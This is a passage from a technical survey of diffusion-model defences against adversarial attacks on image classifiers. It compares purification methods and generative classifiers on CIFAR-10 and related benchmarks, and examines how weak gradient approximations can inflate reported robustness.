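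The second explanation seems to account for most of the gap. Li and colleagues compared DDPM, a random sampler, with DDIM, which is deterministic after the initial noise is added. They attacked both using PGD with 200 steps, 20 draws per step and exact gradients. With 100 reverse steps, robust accuracy was 45.83% for DDPM and 41.21% for DDIM, a difference of under five points instead of more than thirty. With a single reverse step, DDIM still had 41.41% robust and 91.80% clean accuracy, whereas DDPM's clean accuracy was only 17.58%. A purifier can therefore be about a hundred times faster than the original with a modest loss of robustness.

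*Purify++* (Zhang, Luo and Zhang, 2023) makes the amount of randomness adjustable. A coefficient λ scales the fresh noise in the reverse equation from 0 (none) to 1 (the usual amount), and the score term changes with it so that the distribution of images at each time stays the same. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, robust accuracy was highest at λ = 0.75, at 93.36%, compared with 90.51% at 0 and 92.98% at 1. The method also replaces DiffPure's diffusion model with EDM, a newer type that adds noise without shrinking the image, and uses Heun's method, a more accurate solver for the reverse equation. Heun's method gave far better images than the simple solver when the model generated them from pure noise, but it made little difference to purification, where robust accuracy with 25 steps was 88.07% with Heun's method and 88.04% with the simple solver.

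On CIFAR-10, the complete Purify++ method was 89.91% accurate on clean images and 83.33% accurate under BPDA with EOT at 8/255, the strongest attack in the evaluation. The latter figure was about two points above DiffPure's. But DiffPure's 81% accuracy under the same kind of attack fell to about 47% when the attack computed gradients through the purifier, so the Purify++ result is little evidence of how well the method would withstand a fully informed attacker.

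### Guiding the reverse process

In *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022), Wang, Lyu and colleagues proposed GDMP, a method that keeps the output close to the input. At each reverse step, GDMP measures the distance between the partly denoised image and the input, and uses the gradient of that distance to pull the image towards the input. The distance can be the mean squared error or SSIM, a measure of structural similarity. This guidance allows more noise to be added without losing the object, and it improved robustness against attacks designed without the purifier in mind.

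The obvious difficulty is that the input contains the perturbation. Lee and Kim tested GDMP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with and without guidance (accuracies in percent):

| Guidance | Clean | BPDA | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70 | 75.23 | 38.44 |
| Mean squared error | 89.96 | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| SSIM | 93.75 | 74.02 | 6.88 |

BPDA, which ignores the purifier's gradients, gives almost the same result in all three rows. Under PGD with gradients through a shortened purification, each gain in clean accuracy came with a much larger loss of robustness. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with a larger classifier and other norms. Adding guidance to DiffPure lowered accuracy from 42.2% to 22.07% under ℓ∞ attacks and from 60.8% to 35.74% under ℓ2 attacks. Guidance towards the input is probably a mistake against an informed attacker, at least when it continues to the end of the reverse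 process.

*Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) uses a classifier's predictions to steer the reverse process towards a class, to keep the image from drifting into a different one as the noise is removed. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, object that the classifier makes these predictions before purification has finished, while the image still contains some of the attack. If the attack has already made the prediction wrong, guidance pushes the image further into the wrong class, away from the decision boundary. How serious this is depends on how much of the perturbation remains when the classifier makes its prediction. In any case, the attacker can also target the guiding classifier, so a convincing test has to include its gradients in the attack.

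### Several rounds with increasing noise

Lee and Kim instead purify the image repeatedly, starting with little noise. For CIFAR-10 they use eight rounds of noising and denoising: four with 30 forward steps, then two with 50 and two with 125. The standard deviation of the noise rises from about 0.11 in the first rounds to about 0.39 in the last. They chose this schedule because light early rounds improved robustness in their experiments. These rounds may help by removing part of the perturbation while the object is still clear, so that the heavier rounds start from a better image.

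Each round uses as many denoising steps as forward steps, and the defence combines ten complete runs. So one prediction takes 4,700 passes through the diffusion network, compared with 100 for DiffPure at t\* = 0.1.

Lee and Kim attacked 512 images using PGD with 200 steps and 20 random draws per step. Backpropagating through the whole defence would have needed too much memory, so they tried several surrogates with fewer denoising steps and reported the lowest accuracy. With WideResNet-28-10, the schedule reached 90.16% clean accuracy and 55.82% under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, nine points above DiffPure under the same type of attack. Under ℓ2 attacks at 0.5, it reached 83.59%, compared with 79.45% for DiffPure. The best adversarially trained networks of the same size were more accurate under both attacks, at 66.01% for ℓ∞ and 85.05% for ℓ2.

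Some of the nine-point gain may come from a weaker attack, because a short surrogate represents the defence less well as the defence adds rounds. In a simpler test with equal rounds, attacks through two or three rounds did better against defences with three or five rounds than attacks that used as many rounds as the defence. This suggests that gradients become less useful as the chain gets longer, so perturbations that fool the defence may still exist.

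### ADBM: training the denoiser on attacks

The methods so far use a denoiser that has learned to remove Gaussian noise, and rely on it to discard the perturbation as well. Li and colleagues train it to do both. Their Adversarial Diffusion Bridge Model (ADBM) starts the reverse process at a noised adversarial image and is meant to end at the clean one. Along the way, the share of the perturbation δ in the image should fall to zero. Write T for the number of forward steps, with ᾱ_t as before. The training images are

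x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1−ᾱ_t) · n + [ᾱ_T(1−ᾱ_t) / (√ᾱ_t(1−ᾱ_T))] · δ.

At t = T the last coefficient equals √ᾱ_T, so the image contains the whole perturbation, shrunk like everything else. At t = 0 the coefficient is zero. The network no longer learns to predict n alone, but

n + [ᾱ_T√(1−ᾱ_t) / ((1−ᾱ_T)√ᾱ_t)] · δ.

With T = 100 on the schedule above, the factor in front of δ is about 2.9 at the start of the reverse process. Multiplying it by the standard deviation of the noise, 0.32, gives 0.95, which is exactly the coefficient of δ in the noised image. A perfect prediction would therefore remove both the noise and the perturbation.

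Training needs perturbations that survive purification. To find them, Li and colleagues fix t and n for each image, estimate the clean image in one step, and run three steps of PGD against a frozen classifier that takes this estimate as input. They limit perturbations to 8/255 in ℓ∞ norm. Fixing the random draws within each training step removes the need to average over them. Fine-tuning an existing diffusion model this way took 30,000 steps, about a tenth of the original training. Leaving out the classifier or letting either t or n vary lowered average robust accuracy by more than three points.

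All purifiers were tested with PGD (200 steps, 20 draws per step), using exact gradients computed by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. ADBM and DiffPure both used 100 forward steps and five DDIM steps. The adversarially trained network in the table was tested with AutoAttack instead. Like the purifiers, it used a WideResNet-70-16, and it was trained with about 50 million images generated by a diffusion model. The attack budgets were 8/255 in ℓ∞, 12 in ℓ1 and 1 in ℓ2. The figures are CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent.

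| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 93.25 | 70.72 | 8.48 | 28.98 | 36.06 |
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 | 49.1 |
| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 53.5 |

ADBM gained 5.5 points under ℓ∞, the norm it was trained on, and nearly as much under ℓ1, so its training transferred across norms much better than ordinary adversarial training did. Its 2.5-point gain under ℓ2 is close to the variation between runs, about two points. The table doesn't give union accuracy, which could be well below the accuracy under any single norm. Li and colleagues also tested patches and attacks built with diffusion models, which differ more from the training examples, but only with attackers who could not see the defence.

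The theorem for ADBM is stronger than DiffPure's bound in theory but not in practice. It limits the expected squared distance between the purified and clean images to a constant times the training loss. Zero loss would therefore mean perfect recovery, but the loss can't reach zero because many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. A small loss on training perturbations also gives no guarantee for a different kind of attack, or for one optimised against the finished ADBM.

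### NADD: more noise and a correction

One response to a perturbation that survives moderate noise is to add far more noise. NADD (Noise Amplified Diffusion Defence), published by Nguyen and colleagues in January 2026, does this with EDM, which adds noise without reducing the image's contrast. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, the best noise standard deviation was 16. The length of a full ℓ∞ perturbation is only about a fifth of that, so the noise hides it. The noise also hides most of the image, which the defence then has to restore.

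It does so with a "ring proximity correction". The defence takes the input x_a, which may be adversarial, and adds a random vector u whose length lies between two limits, κ_min and κ_max. At reverse step i it then computes

next image = (1−w_i) · (the solver's next image) + w_i · (x_a + u).

The weight w_i decreases as the noise decreases and is zero below a chosen noise level. The limits on u should keep the output close to the input but not identical to it. NADD also adds a little fresh noise at each reverse step.

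The correction restores the perturbation along with the image. The vector u hardly masks it, because a random vector in 3,072 dimensions has almost no component along any given direction. Most of the removal must therefore happen after the correction stops. The ablations support this reading. Robust accuracy was close to zero when the correction ran to the end, and stopping it at a noise level between 0.4 and 0.6 greatly improved robustness. At 0.585, the setting for ℓ∞ attacks, a full perturbation is about six standard deviations long, which is similar to DiffPure with a somewhat larger t\*.

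Raising the initial noise helped, up to a deviation of 16. Nguyen and colleagues conjecture that the extra noise disrupts white-box attacks, which depend on estimates from the diffusion model. If that is right, some of the gain comes from making the attacker's gradients worse, and a better attack could remove that part of the gain.

NADD needs at most 38 time steps, so the attacker can compute gradients through the full defence. On CIFAR-10 it was tested against AutoAttack and PGD with 200 steps, both with 20 draws per step. With WideResNet-28-10 and ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, NADD was 90.22% accurate on clean images, 59.52% under PGD and 71.09% under AutoAttack. The PGD figure is 3.7 points above that of Lee and Kim's schedule but below that of adversarial training. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, AutoAttack was the stronger attack, and NADD was 85.30% accurate under PGD and 81.03% under AutoAttack. A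 fair comparison uses the lower figure for each defence, which puts NADD behind Lee and Kim's 83.59%.

The paper also claims a record of 44.23% on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, under ℓ∞ AutoAttack at 4/255. It compares this with 42.15% for Lee and Kim's schedule, but that figure comes from PGD with EOT, which was the stronger ℓ∞ attack against both defences on CIFAR-10. The two numbers therefore don't show which defence is more robust. The gain in speed is much clearer. On the same type of GPU, an ImageNet prediction took 1.08 seconds with NADD and 46.98 seconds with Lee and Kim's eight rounds.

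## Purification by optimising the input

The purifiers described so far add noise to an image and then run the reverse process to remove it. Another family skips the reverse process. It keeps the diffusion model fixed and takes gradient steps on the pixel values to raise the model's likelihood bound. These methods assume that a perturbed image is less probable under the model than the clean image it came from, so raising its probability should lead back to an image that the classifier gets right. They have scored well in published tests, but a purifier made of gradient steps is unusually hard to attack properly, and the scores depend heavily on how the testers dealt with that difficulty.

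### Likelihood maximisation and ScoreOpt

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, introduced likelihood maximisation as the first stage of a classifier built from a diffusion model. They also tested it in front of an ordinary network. The purifier looks for

min over x̂ of L(x̂) = E[ w_t · ‖n_θ(x̂_t, t) − n‖² ], subject to ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ r,

where x is the input, x̂_t is x̂ with noise added, and r is 8/255. L is the denoising error, so lowering it raises the likelihood bound. The defender does not know the true label, so the network predicts the noise without one. The purifier starts from x̂ = x and m = 0 and takes five steps. Each step draws one noise level and one noise sample, computes the gradient g of the resulting error, and updates

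m ← μ·m − g/‖g‖₁,

x̂ ← clip( x̂ + a·m ),

with μ = 1 and a = 0.1. The vector m accumulates past gradients, and the clipping keeps every value within r of the input.

Taken literally, this formula hardly changes the image, because dividing by ‖g‖₁, the sum of absolute values, limits the total change over five steps to 1.5, an average of an eighth of an intensity level per value. In the experiments, however, robust accuracy rose and then fell as r increased, so the implementation probably divides by the mean absolute value instead. The purifier cannot undo the attack when r is too small, and it may turn the image into a different class when r is too large.

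ScoreOpt (Zhang, Luo and Zhang, 2023, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*) minimises nearly the same quantity. It adds noise n without shrinking the image, x_t = x + σ_t·n, and uses the network's one-step estimate of the clean image, D(x_t, t) = x_t + σ_t²·s(x_t, t), where s is the score. Its basic loss is ‖D(x_t, t) − x‖². Substituting s = −n_θ/σ_t, where n_θ is the network's noise prediction, gives D = x + σ_t·(n − n_θ), so the loss equals σ_t²·‖n_θ − n‖², which is the denoising error with more weight on the noisier levels.

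The two methods differ mainly in how they stop the image from drifting. Likelihood maximisation sets the hard limit r. ScoreOpt has no such limit, and with the basic loss alone, both clean and robust accuracy fell when it took too many steps. Penalising the squared distance to the input kept clean accuracy high but greatly reduced robust accuracy, much as guidance towards the input did in GDMP. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a different penalty,

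‖D(x + σ_t·n₁, t) − D(x_a + σ_t·n₂, t)‖²,

which compares the denoised current image with the denoised input x_a. If denoising removes the perturbation, the penalty preserves the object without pulling the perturbation back in. One version, ScoreOpt-O, updates the image itself. The other, ScoreOpt-N, updates a noised copy and then denoises it in one pass. About five steps are enough for either.

Both methods did well on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With a WideResNet-70-16, likelihood maximisation reached 87.89% clean accuracy and 71.68% under AutoAttack, which used the identity in place of the purifier's gradient. Under StAdv it reached 87.50%, compared with 12.89% for DiffPure in the same study. ScoreOpt-N with a WideResNet-28-10 reached 90.59% under BPDA with EOT. On CIFAR-100, ScoreOpt-O reached 66.99% under the same attack, about 18 points above a tuned version of DiffPure.

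ScoreOpt's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 67.68% under a PGD attack with EOT that computed gradients through a single denoising pass. This method still only approximates the true gradient, but it does so better than treating purification as the identity function. Combining ScoreOpt with an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 gave 72.57%, almost the same as the 72.46% listed for that network alone.

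### AAOpt: a learned model of the perturbation

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a clean image x given the input x_a is proportional to p(x) · p(x_a given x). The diffusion model supplies the first factor. The second describes what attacks look like, and likelihood maximisation and ScoreOpt replace it with a distance limit or a penalty. Wesego and Rooshenas (2025), in *Adversary Aware Optimization for Robust Defense*, learn it instead. Their method, AAOpt, minimises

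−log p_θ(x) − λ · log p_pert(x − x_a),

where p_pert scores how much the difference between the current image and the input resembles an adversarial perturbation. In *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), they describe p_pert as a second network trained on generated adversarial examples. It works like a small diffusion model of perturbations. It adds noise to the difference x − x_a and predicts that noise, and a low prediction error counts as a high likelihood.

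The gradient steps can therefore remove structured patterns typical of attacks and leave other details alone. The drawback is that the defence's training uses attacks, as ADBM's does. The original evaluation also gave the defence more random draws than the attack. When Wesego and Rooshenas later re-ran AAOpt, they used 20 draws for both.

### TARO: images denoised at several noise levels

TARO (Temporal Adversarial Rectification Optimization), published in May 2026, needs no model of the perturbation. At each step it makes a slightly noisy copy of the current image and a much noisier one, and denoises each in a single pass. The results are u_fine, which keeps more detail and possibly some of the attack, and u_coarse, which is smoother. TARO combines them into a target:

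x_target = u_coarse + γ·(u_fine − u_coarse).

The method then moves the image x towards the target x_target by lowering ‖x_target − x‖², treating x_target as a constant. The main CIFAR-10 tests of this version, TARO-2, used 20 steps and γ = 1.4. TARO-3 adds a third noise level between the other two.

At γ = 1.4 the target is 1.4·u_fine − 0.4·u_coarse, so TARO subtracts part of the coarse image, which sharpens the result. If the coarse image has 3.5 times as much blur as the fine one, the blur cancels exactly. But if u_fine keeps more of an attack's perturbation than u_coarse does, the target keeps more of it than either image. This fits poorly with the paper's account, in which the coarse image provides the robustness.

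The coarse image also contributed little under ℓ∞ attacks in the experiments. Robust accuracy was 85.93% at γ = 1, where the target excludes the coarse image, and 87.04% at γ = 1.5, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Under ℓ2 attacks, increasing γ from 1 to 1.5 raised accuracy from 63.40% to 69.33%. A further penalty on disagreement between the denoised images raised it to 89.05%. Most of TARO's lead over ScoreOpt under ℓ∞ attacks must therefore come from something other than combining noise levels, possibly the larger number of steps or the effect of the fixed target on the attacker's gradients.

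### Gradients through an inner optimisation loop

To attack any of these purifiers, one needs the derivative of the purified image with respect to the input. For a single step of plain gradient descent with step size η,

x₁ = x₀ − η∇L(x₀),

the derivative is I − η∇²L(x₀), where I is the identity matrix and ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives, the curvature of the loss. For several steps, the derivative is the product of one such matrix per step.

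An attacker who treats ∇L(x₀) as a constant loses the second term and gets I, which is the correct derivative for a purifier that adds the same correction to every input. The attack is then BPDA with the identity, even if the attacker meant to compute exact gradients. This mistake is easy to make because PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, does not by default keep the information needed to differentiate a gradient. Averaging over more random draws does not restore the missing term.

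A two-coordinate loss shows how much this can matter. Let L = ½(0.9·x₁² + 0.1·x₂²), where x₁ and x₂ now stand for the two coordinates of one image, measured from the most probable image. With η = 1, each step multiplies the first coordinate by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the second by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. After five steps, a perturbation in the first coordinate shrinks to 0.00001 of its original size, and one in the second shrinks to 0.59.

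Now suppose the classifier is ten times as sensitive to the first coordinate as to the second. An attacker who treats the purifier as the identity puts over 99% of an ℓ2 budget ε into the first coordinate, where the purifier erases it, and shifts the classifier's score by only 0.059ε. An attacker with the full gradient puts the budget into the second coordinate and shifts the score by 0.59ε, ten times as much. With an ℓ∞ budget, both attackers would do equally well in this example, because the limit applies to each coordinate separately and the approximate gradient has the right sign in both. On real images the curvature mixes pixels, so the approximate gradient can also have the wrong sign.

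Curvature can also be negative. Less probable images usually lie between two plausible ones, and the purifier pushes inputs on either side of this region further apart. At a curvature of −0.5, each step multiplies a perturbation by 1.5, and five steps multiply it by 7.6. An informed attacker can look for directions of negative curvature, but the identity does not show where they are.

The checks on likelihood maximisation and ScoreOpt used only one purification step, where the problem is small. Chen and colleagues ran out of memory when computing exact gradients through more than one step. With one step, their full classifier's accuracy was 69.53% under exact gradients and 69.92% under BPDA, and they concluded that BPDA was sufficient. Zhang and colleagues also found almost no difference between exact gradients and their one-pass surrogate. In the example above, however, the attacker who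 uses the identity achieves 81% of the informed attacker's effect after one step but 10% after five. Close agreement at one step is therefore weak evidence about the defence that people would actually use.

Earlier defences of this general type have a poor record. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine defences that adapt the input or the network at prediction time, and found all nine less robust than their designers had reported. The robust accuracy of one fell from 51.02% to 3.7%, and that of the score-based purifier of Yoon, Hwang and Lee fell from 69.71% to 33.7%. Four made an already robust classifier worse. The paper also warns that BPDA with the identity can be a weak attack on procedures with many iterations.

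Wesego and Rooshenas most directly compare attacks with and without the second-order terms, though on a different defence, CLIPure. It optimises an image's representation in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIPure's two versions originally had accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. When Wesego and Rooshenas kept the second-order terms in the attack, both fell to 0.0%.

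### TARO under attack

TARO's fixed target creates the same problem in another form. If the optimiser is plain gradient descent, one step gives

x_new = (1 − 2η)·x + 2η·x_target(x).

The target depends on x through the denoiser, so the derivative of the updated x with respect to x is (1 − 2η)·I + 2η·J, where J is the derivative of the target. J contains the curvature of log p(x_t), because the denoiser is built from the gradient of log p(x_t). The defender can save time by treating the target as a constant when computing the update, but an attacker who does the same when differentiating drops J and is left with (1 − 2η)·I, a multiple of the identity.

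TARO's main PGD results use a one-step approximation of the gradient through the purification loop rather than the full derivative. The table shows robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10. Clean accuracy was between 89% and 94% throughout.

| Defence | BPDA, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 | AutoAttack | Low-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreOpt-O | 81.36 | 64.96 | 79.09 | 74.22 | – |
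| AAOpt | 91.36 | 85.12 | 86.40 | 85.54 | 85.41 |
| TARO-2 | 88.90 | 88.27 | 69.21 | 71.09 | – |
| TARO-2 with AAOpt's perturbation model | 92.49 | 86.91 | 88.19 | 87.50 | 90.10 |

BPDA ran for 50 steps with 15 draws per step, and PGD ran for 20 steps with 20 draws. Lee and Kim used 200 PGD steps against their own purifier. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2.

TARO-2's 88.27% under ℓ∞ PGD is probably too high. Switching from BPDA to PGD lowered ScoreOpt-O's accuracy by 16 points but made almost no difference for TARO-2, which suggests that the one-step gradient was little more useful to the attacker than BPDA's identity approximation. TARO-2 is also the only defence in the table that did worse under ℓ2 PGD than under ℓ∞ PGD. Wesego and Rooshenas attribute this to ℓ2 perturbations being smoother and more spread out. But an ℓ2 perturbation of this size also fits within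 the ℓ∞ budget if it is spread evenly. If the successful ℓ2 perturbations are spread out, many of them should also have worked as ℓ∞ attacks, which means the ℓ∞ attack failed to find them.

Wesego and Rooshenas tested whether the fixed target hides gradients by letting the gradient flow through it. TARO-2's accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD fell only from 88.27% to 86.51%, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the change also alters the purifier's own update, so the two figures are for slightly different defences. A cleaner test would keep the purifier unchanged and let the gradient flow through the target only in the attack.

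The AutoAttack column comes closest to this. The attack, run on 128 images, differentiates through the whole optimisation loop. Wesego and Rooshenas do not state which norm it used. If it was ℓ∞, the fuller gradients lowered TARO-2's accuracy by 17 points, to below that of ScoreOpt-O. If it was ℓ2, all four results are within five points of those in the ℓ2 PGD column, and TARO's ℓ∞ robustness has not been tested with full gradients. They also do not state whether the attack restored the derivatives of the parts that the purifier holds fixed, which include network outputs in AAOpt as well. The combined method's lead over AAOpt in this column is two or three images.

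The low-frequency attack, DiffBreak, makes smooth changes that a denoiser tends to keep. It reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0%, while TARO with the perturbation model kept 90.10%. This test used 100 attack steps and 20 draws on 64 images, averaged over three trials. It did not include TARO without the perturbation model, which is the version that trains on no attacks. When Wesego and Rooshenas instead computed the perturbations on DiffPure and transferred them, the combined method was 94.7% accurate, which mainly shows that the perturbations were specific to DiffPure.

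The only attack used on CIFAR-100 was ℓ∞ BPDA. TARO-2 reached 66.71% and TARO-3 with the perturbation model reached 72.41%, compared with 66.11% for ScoreOpt-O. These figures are the least informative of the set because BPDA ignores the curvature.

The settings also changed with the attack. On CIFAR-10, TARO-2 started from a noise time twice as high under BPDA as under PGD, and the combined method used a step size of 0.1 under PGD and 0.02 under BPDA. A defender has to choose one setting before knowing which attack will be used, so the best figures in different columns do not measure the performance of a single defence.

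## Conditional diffusion models as classifiers

A purifier passes its output to an ordinary classifier, which can fail if even a small part of the perturbation remains. A diffusion model that takes a class label as an extra input can classify the image itself. It estimates how probable the image is under each class, and Bayes' rule turns those estimates into a prediction.

### From Bayes' rule to denoising errors

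Most image classifiers are discriminative, which means that they learn p(y given x), the probability of each label for a given image. A generative classifier learns p(x given y), the probability of the image for a given label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y given x) = p(x given y) · p(y) / Σ_c p(x given c) · p(c).

If all classes are equally common, p(y) cancels, and the prediction is the class with the highest p(x given y). A diffusion model can't compute this probability exactly, but the likelihood bound still holds when the network receives the label. Write the average denoising error for class y as

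L_y(x) = E[ w_t · ‖n_θ(x_t, t, y) − n‖² ].

Putting −L_y(x) in place of log p(x given y) gives

p(y given x) ≈ exp(−L_y(x)) / Σ_c exp(−L_c(x)).

Chen and colleagues prove that this approximation is exact if the gap between the log-likelihood and the bound is zero for every class. The gap only needs to be the same for every class, because it then cancels. The approximation goes wrong when the gap differs between classes, which an attacker may be able to cause.

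The resulting diffusion classifier works as follows:

1. Add noise n to the image at level t.
2. Run the network on the noisy image once per candidate class, with that class as the label.
3. Measure the squared error of each noise prediction.
4. Repeat at other noise levels and average the errors for each class.
5. Choose the class with the lowest average.

Here is a made-up example with two classes and three noise levels. Each error is a sum over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and every w_t is 1.

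| Noise level | Error as "cat" | Error as "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,500.0 | 1,501.5 |
| Medium | 400.0 | 403.0 |
| High | 80.0 | 81.5 |
| Average | 660.0 | 662.0 |

The probability of "cat" is 1/(1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 0.88, and that of "dog" is 0.12. These probabilities depend only on the difference of 2 between the errors. Scaling both errors by the same positive factor changes the confidence but not the choice of class. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024), a follow-up that proves guarantees for classifiers of this kind, divides each error by the number of values, which would lower the probability of "cat" in this example to 0.5002.

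With K classes and T noise levels, one prediction takes K×T passes through the network. At 1,000 noise levels, that is 10,000 passes for CIFAR-10, 43,000 for GTSRB and 100,000 for CIFAR-100. Using 100 levels reduces each count to a tenth. Chen and colleagues measured 9.76 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image on one GPU, compared with 0.01 seconds for a large WideResNet. If the time grows in proportion to the number of classes, an image would take about 42 seconds with 43 classes and 98 seconds with 100.

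### The argument for robustness

The case for generative classifiers goes roughly like this:

1. A discriminative network can use any pattern that separates the classes in training, including faint ones that people don't notice.
2. A generative classifier scores how well each class fits the whole image.
3. To change its prediction, an attacker must make a wrong class fit the whole image better than the right one does.
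4. A slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so "cat" should still fit best.

Step 4 is the critical step. The classifier compares how well an image fits each of two classes, and much of the image, such as the grass behind the animal, fits both about equally well. In the example above, the attacker needs to shift the difference between the two errors by only 2, about 0.3% of either error. Whether a small perturbation can do that depends on how quickly L_cat − L_dog changes as the pixels change, and Bayes' rule does not limit that rate.

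### Generative classifiers before diffusion

The argument can be made rigorous on simple images. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) trained one variational autoencoder per digit, a generative model that turns a short hidden code into an image. To classify an image, their "analysis by synthesis" model searches each digit's codes for the one that best reproduces the image. The search tries 8,000 random codes and improves the best with 50 gradient steps. Each digit's score depends mainly on the Euclidean distance between the image and that digit's best reproduction of it.

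Let r be this distance for the right digit and d the smallest distance for any wrong one. A perturbation of ℓ2 length ε can raise r by at most ε and lower d by at most ε. The right digit therefore still fits best as long as

ε < (d − r)/2.

The full bound also includes a penalty for unlikely codes and assumes that the search finds the best code. The guaranteed length averaged 0.69 over the test set, compared with 0.48 for an earlier guarantee.

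The model was 99.0% accurate on clean digits. The table compares it with the ℓ∞-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and each figure is the accuracy under all attacks of that type combined.

| Attack limit | Analysis by synthesis | ℓ∞ adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 length of 1.5 | 80% | 35% |
| 12 changed pixels | 78% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ change of 0.3 | 8% | 88% |

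The ℓ∞ result fits the bound. An attacker who changes all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 8.4, whereas the median successful ℓ2 attack on this model moved it only 2.3. A version that first rounded each pixel to black or white kept 77% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attacks, but rounding works because nearly all MNIST pixels are already black or white.

Schott and colleagues could not compute exact gradients through the search, so they estimated them numerically. They also ran attacks that use only the predicted label, and wrote a new attack that moves the image towards a wrong digit's best reproduction. They acknowledge that the lack of exact gradients may still have favoured their model. The method also did not scale, which was a larger problem. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 54%.

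Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) ran into the same limit in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, which compared generative and discriminative classifiers built from similar networks with latent variables. Their fully generative classifiers scored under 50% on clean CIFAR-10 images, so they used only the airplane and frog classes, where clean accuracy was above 90%. They found the generative classifiers more robust, but telling airplanes from frogs is far easier than choosing among ten classes.

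They also used the model's probabilities to reject suspicious inputs. If an attack causes a cat picture to be labelled "dog", the probability of the image given that label should be unusually low for a dog picture. They set the threshold to reject 5% of clean training images. The gradient-based attackers in these tests knew the classifier but not the detector, so the detection rates are weak evidence of how well the method would detect an attacker who tries to fool both.

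Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) prove in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that even a nearly perfect model of p(x given y) is not guaranteed to reject attacked inputs with high probability. This is because training raises the average likelihood of real images, and strange images occur so rarely that they barely affect that average. A model can therefore train almost perfectly and still give strange images high probability. Their own model was robust on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. They also found that a pixel-by-pixel blend of two CIFAR-10 images often had a higher likelihood than either original, although such blends look like nothing in the training data.

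### A score-based classifier with no robustness

Better generative models might have solved these problems. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) trained a diffusion model with the class label as an input. They computed the likelihood, instead of using the bound, by following the deterministic version of the diffusion process from the image to pure noise and tracking how it stretches or compresses volume. The model's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.04%, close to the 95.42% of a comparable discriminative network.

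The classifier's accuracy was 0.00% under PGD at 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2. The gradients took so much compute that the test used only 216 images, but the small sample hardly matters when the result is zero. The classifier also gained little on ordinary corruptions. It averaged 76.24% across all types, compared with 74.42% for the discriminative network, but when the noise corruptions were excluded it scored lower, with 75.71% against 80.21%.

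Zimmermann and colleagues first checked whether blended images were to blame. Their model gave blends lower likelihoods than the originals, as it should, so they ruled this out. They offer two other explanations:

- **Distance.** Euclidean distance is a useful measure of similarity between MNIST digits but a poor one between photographs. The guarantee for analysis by synthesis depends on that distance.
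- **Dimension.** An earlier hypothesis holds that a robust generative classifier needs a short hidden code. A diffusion model's hidden state has as many values as the image.

They did not test either explanation. The second cannot be the full explanation, because the diffusion classifier of Chen and colleagues has no short code either and was 35.94% accurate under AutoAttack at the same ℓ∞ budget. The difference more likely comes from the noise. Zimmermann's classifier starts from the image without added noise, so the perturbation enters at full strength. The diffusion classifier gives its network only noisy copies and averages over many noise levels, which probably makes its scores change more slowly with the pixels.

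### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

**The theoretical optimum.** Chen and colleagues begin with the best possible diffusion model for a finite set of labelled images. Given a noisy image x_t and a class, this model considers every image x_i of that class, calculates the probability s_i that x_t came from x_i, and averages the corresponding noise predictions. When the true noise is subtracted, it cancels, and the score for class y becomes

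−E[ ᾱ_t/(1−ᾱ_t) · ‖ Σ_i s_i · (x − x_i) ‖² ].

The classifier chooses the class whose stored images are closest to the input, giving the most weight to low noise levels. AutoAttack failed to fool it on any test image at either standard perturbation budget.

This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the stored set includes the test images. An attacked test image is very close to its original, which the classifier has stored with the correct label, so almost any nearest-neighbour method would pass this test. The result shows that the formula has no hidden flaw, but not that a model trained on some images would be robust on others.

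The trained diffusion classifier was 93.55% accurate on clean images, 35.94% under ℓ∞ AutoAttack and 76.95% under ℓ2. Its denoising errors on attacked images were much larger than the optimal model's. Chen and colleagues suggest that either the network estimates the density poorly for these images or the bound is loose.

The proposed remedy, the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC), purifies the image by likelihood maximisation before classifying it. With one pass per class and noise level, RDC reached 80.07% accuracy under ℓ∞ AutoAttack, which used BPDA for the purification step, but clean accuracy fell to 88.18%. Replacing likelihood maximisation with DiffPure gave 69.92%, compared with 75.67% for a faster version of RDC.

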